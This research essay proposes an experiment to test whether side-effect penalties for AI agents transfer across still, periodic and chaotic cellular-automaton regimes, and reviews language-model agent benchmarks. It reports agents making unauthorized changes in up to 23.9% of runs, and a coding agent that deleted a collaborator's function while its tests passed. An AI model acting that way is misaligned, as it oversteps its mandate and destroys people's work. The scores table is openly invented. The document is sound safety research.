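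AUP's SafeLife results suggest that this matters, since extra green cells reduced AUP's benefit more than spawners did. *Task Success Is Not Enough* seems at first to show the same for language models. In its benchmark, agents made unauthorized changes in 9.4% of runs when the target had no related items, 22.1% when it belonged to something like a recurring meeting or an email thread, and 21.0% when related records were in other programs.

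The difference comes almost entirely from ambiguous requests, where the agent should have asked which item the user meant. Without those requests, the rates calculated from the published figures are about 9%, 9% and 7%. Crowded surroundings were dangerous mainly when the agent had to guess its target. A benchmark that varies density should therefore keep the task equally clear at every density, or it will measure confusion about the task instead of carelessness.

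### Control and competence

*Control of Cellular Automata by Moving Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (Bagnoli, Sellami and colleagues, 2026) shows how much an agent's control can depend on the environment's dynamics. Its agents try to bring the share of living cells on a board to a target. Each agent moves around the board, counts the living cells among its own cell and the eight neighbours, and can change only the cell it is on. It learns what to do for each count from zero to nine by flipping the cell and looking at the count one step later. If the count moved closer to the target, the agent becomes more likely to make the same change again.

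Under the identity rule, where nothing changes by itself, the agents learned to add a cell when the count was too low and remove one when it was too high, which brought the board close to the target. In the Game of Life, boards left alone settled at densities of no more than about 3%. A lone agent given a target in this range always drove the system to extinction. Several agents together kept the board alive while they were learning, but the strategy they learned still killed everything when they applied it. This was partly because a single cell added to an empty area dies at the next step. No action there seemed to help, so the agents never learned to restart growth.

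One measure of control is how far an agent without a penalty can move the world towards the target from where it would otherwise have ended up. Bagnoli and colleagues also tried a slightly altered identity rule, under which the density did not fall below 0.38 by itself. Twenty agents with a target of zero reduced it to about 0.3, roughly a fifth of the way. In the Game of Life, twenty agents trying to fill the board reached a density of only 0.06, about 3% of the way.

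These exploratory results come from very simple agents that judge each action by its effect one step later, and they do not show that the Game of Life is uncontrollable. PPO agents in SafeLife work under the same rule and earn about three quarters of the reward in removal levels, though their tasks are local and the cells around them are frozen. A benchmark therefore has to measure control for a particular agent and task.

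Side effects are hard to interpret without this measurement. An agent that aims for a density of 2% and leaves an empty board has failed at its task and also destroyed everything on the board. A penalty tuned on such an agent would mostly correct for its incompetence. An agent that can hardly affect its world will look safe under any penalty. Burden and colleagues found that side effects first rose and then fell as agents earned more reward, so two regimes could show different damage merely because their agents had reached different points on that curve.

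A benchmark designer has to match agents' competence across regimes before comparing their side effects. They can train agents without an impact penalty in each regime, save copies during training, and compare copies that earn the same share of the available reward, say 60%. If no agent reaches 60% in the chaotic regime, the designer should choose a lower share that agents can reach in every regime. Penalized training can then start from the matched copies.

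Matching also makes comparisons between language models clearer. In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, DeepSeek V3.2 achieved the user's goal in 87.6% of runs and GPT-5.4 in 88.1%, but DeepSeek V3.2 made unauthorized changes in 23.9% of runs and GPT-5.4 in 7.5%. Since their success rates were nearly equal, such a large gap in unauthorized changes is hard to attribute to one model being better at the tasks.

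### A transfer experiment

The direct test of whether a penalty generalizes is to tune its weight β separately in stable, periodic and chaotic environments, then use each tuned weight in all three. Nobody appears to have done this. SafeLife would be a good starting point, using a set of levels that differ only in their background. In every level, the task area and a fixed set of green still lifes would follow the Game of Life, and the agent would have to pass both the green patterns and the background to reach the task.

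- In the still regime, the background consists of patterns that never change.
- In the periodic regime, it consists of oscillators with a period of two. SafeLife's generator can also make longer ones, but the computation grows at least with the fourth power of the period.
- In the chaotic regime, it starts from random cells and follows a different Life-like rule, for instance B35/S236.

All three backgrounds are deterministic, but spawners could later add a fourth, random regime. SafeLife's fences should stop the backgrounds from growing into the empty cells outside them, because both rules require at least three living neighbours for a birth. Before using B35/S236, the designer would have to check that disturbances spread under it and that the background stays disordered for a whole episode. If either test fails, the designer would have to choose another rule.

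SafeLife would need new code to run two rules on one board. CARLE, the simulator introduced in *Carle's Game* (2021), is a reinforcement learning environment for Life-like rules. Its built-in reward is always zero and its agents switch cells on and off directly instead of walking among them, but it would be useful for measuring how different rules respond to disturbances before anyone builds levels from them.

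For each penalty formula, the experiment would go as follows:

1. In each regime, train agents with eight values of β, including zero, and repeat each training run five times.
2. Choose the β with the best average score on levels set aside for tuning.
3. In every regime, train new agents with each of the three chosen weights and with no penalty, again five times each.
4. Score these agents on levels that played no part in training or tuning.

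That makes 120 training runs for tuning and 60 for the final comparison. The score has to be fixed in advance because the best β depends on how heavily the score weights damage relative to reward. A simple choice is the percentage of available reward earned minus the percentage of green patterns destroyed.

The experiment should include both removal and creation tasks, since the same β weighs differently in each. It should be repeated with twice as many green patterns. It should also use both a small set of training levels and an endless supply, because AUP's benefit shrank as the number of levels grew. Every agent should have memory, because oscillators will confuse an agent without it for reasons unrelated to the penalty.

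Testing the trained agents in another regime without further training would take little extra work and would also show whether their learned caution, as well as the weight, carries over.

### Transfer loss

Let Uⱼ(β) be the average test score in regime j of agents trained there with weight β, and let βᵢ be the weight tuned in regime i. The transfer loss is the gap between a locally tuned weight and an imported one:

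L(i → j) = Uⱼ(βⱼ) − Uⱼ(βᵢ)

The scores below are invented to show how this works.

| Weight (invented scores) | Tested in still | Tested in periodic | Tested in chaotic |
|---|---|---|---|
| tuned in still, β = 1 | 70 | 40 | 15 |
| tuned in periodic, β = 0.3 | 62 | 60 | 35 |
| tuned in chaotic, β = 0.1 | 50 | 52 | 45 |
| no penalty | 40 | 35 | 25 |

The penalty weight tuned for the still regime scores 70 there and 15 in the chaotic regime, a drop of 55 points. The best weight for the chaotic regime scores only 45 there, so 25 of those points reflect a harder environment and the other 30 are transfer loss. In this example, the weight tuned for the still regime also does worse in the chaotic regime than no penalty, which scores 25.

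The loss from moving a weight between two regimes can depend on the direction. Here, using the weight tuned in the chaotic regime in the still regime loses 20 points. A designer who could tune in only one regime should choose the periodic one, because its weight never loses more than 10 points.

In a real experiment, a loss would be meaningful only if it were clearly larger than the differences between repeated runs. Some losses could be slightly negative, because the weight that did best on the tuning levels won't always do best on the test levels.

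Wainwright and Eckersley's 2019 results allow a rough comparison of two regimes, still levels and levels with spawners. On the later leaderboard score, using the still-level penalty weight of 1.0 in spawner levels loses about 21 points for removal and 12 for creation. Transferring weights in the other direction loses at most about 10 points. These figures are only a first estimate because they come from one trained agent per weight and the same levels were used for tuning and testing.

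### Three objections

Changing the rule would normally change the task as well. Bringing a board to a chosen density is routine under the identity rule, but Bagnoli and colleagues' agents could not do it in the Game of Life. What counts as harm may also change, because nothing in a chaotic region lasts long enough to be worth preserving cell by cell. Keeping the task and the green patterns under one rule avoids most of this problem, but the experiment then tests only whether a penalty works with a changing background.

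A follow-up could remove the fences so that background disturbances can reach the green patterns. Some patterns would then be destroyed even if the agent did nothing, so the score should count only those that survive when the agent is inactive. A designer would have to define harm to chaotic systems, such as weather or a market, through averages, and choosing levels can't determine which averages matter.

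Training on varied levels might also make separate tuning unnecessary. The experiment can test this by adding a row to the table for a weight tuned on a mixture of all three regimes. If that weight does nearly as well in each regime as the weight tuned for it, designers don't need to know which regime they are in. The mixture would still include only regimes that someone had thought of, so a harder test would tune the weight on two regimes and test it on the third. AUP's benefit shrank as levels were added, even though they all had the same physics, which gives some reason to doubt that training on varied levels is enough.

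The objection that toy automata may not predict how deployed agents behave is harder to answer. Language-model agents work in email accounts and code repositories, where objects have meanings and the agent can ask a user what is allowed. No result about blinkers will give the right setting for such an agent, but the design of the experiment may carry over, with something else in place of β. In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, an instruction to confirm before making changes cut unauthorized changes by 52% to 71% in three models, but it also reduced completed goals by 13 to 17 percentage points. Researchers could tune the strictness of such an instruction in a still environment and test it in a moving one. If the losses followed the same order as in the automata, the automata would be worth studying as a guide. If not, designers should stop relying on them.

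### What recent agent benchmarks vary

Several benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 record side effects of language-model agents, and others change the environment while an agent works or between its attempts. None appears to both vary how the environment changes by itself and score side effects separately.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Shift*, come closest. They let a coding agent work for a while, save its state and continue from there twice, once without interference and once after a change to the code, the tools or the requirements. This resembles a damage-spreading test in which the experimenter disturbs the world instead of the agent. They test 12 kinds of change, each introduced at nine points. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 67% of the undisturbed continuations and 25% of the changed ones, and all 17 systems did worse after a change.

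In one of their cases, an agent was fixing a bug in Django, a web framework, when a collaborator added a new function to the same code. The agent used the function at first, then deleted it. All 39 original tests passed, and only a separate check for the collaborator's work caught the loss. An impact measure that penalizes differences from the starting state would have encouraged the deletion, because removing the function brought the code closer to its original state.

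However, Huang and colleagues combine completing the task, preserving other people's work and avoiding forbidden effects into a single pass or fail. The drop from 67% to 25% therefore doesn't show how often agents did harm and how often they only failed to complete the task. Each run also contains only one change, chosen so that ignoring it can spoil the result, so the experiment compares an unchanging environment with one that changes once.

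*When Nothing Announces the Change* (2026) has a useful control that most benchmarks lack. In one condition the database stays the same in every episode, while in others the records that determine the answer change without notice, with or without unrelated changes. But the benchmark tests whether an agent's memory is out of date, and each episode starts from a clean copy of the database, so damage cannot build up across episodes.

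| Benchmark | What changes without the agent | What the designers vary | How side effects count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | nothing described | wording of the request | separate test for one chosen harm |
| *Task Success Is Not Enough* | nothing | type of trap, links between records | every unauthorized change |
| Froger and colleagues | messages, cancellations and other events | type of task, amount of noise | an extra change fails the task |
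| Huang and colleagues | one update per run | kind and timing of the update | part of the pass-or-fail score |
| *When Nothing Announces the Change* | records, between episodes | whether and how records change | not scored |

The missing benchmark could combine parts of these. It could resume the same saved session in a repository where nobody else is working, in one where a scheduled job rewrites the same files every few minutes, and in one where other people's edits depend on what the agent has just done. Counting unauthorized changes separately from completed tasks in each repository would produce software equivalents of the still, periodic and chaotic columns.
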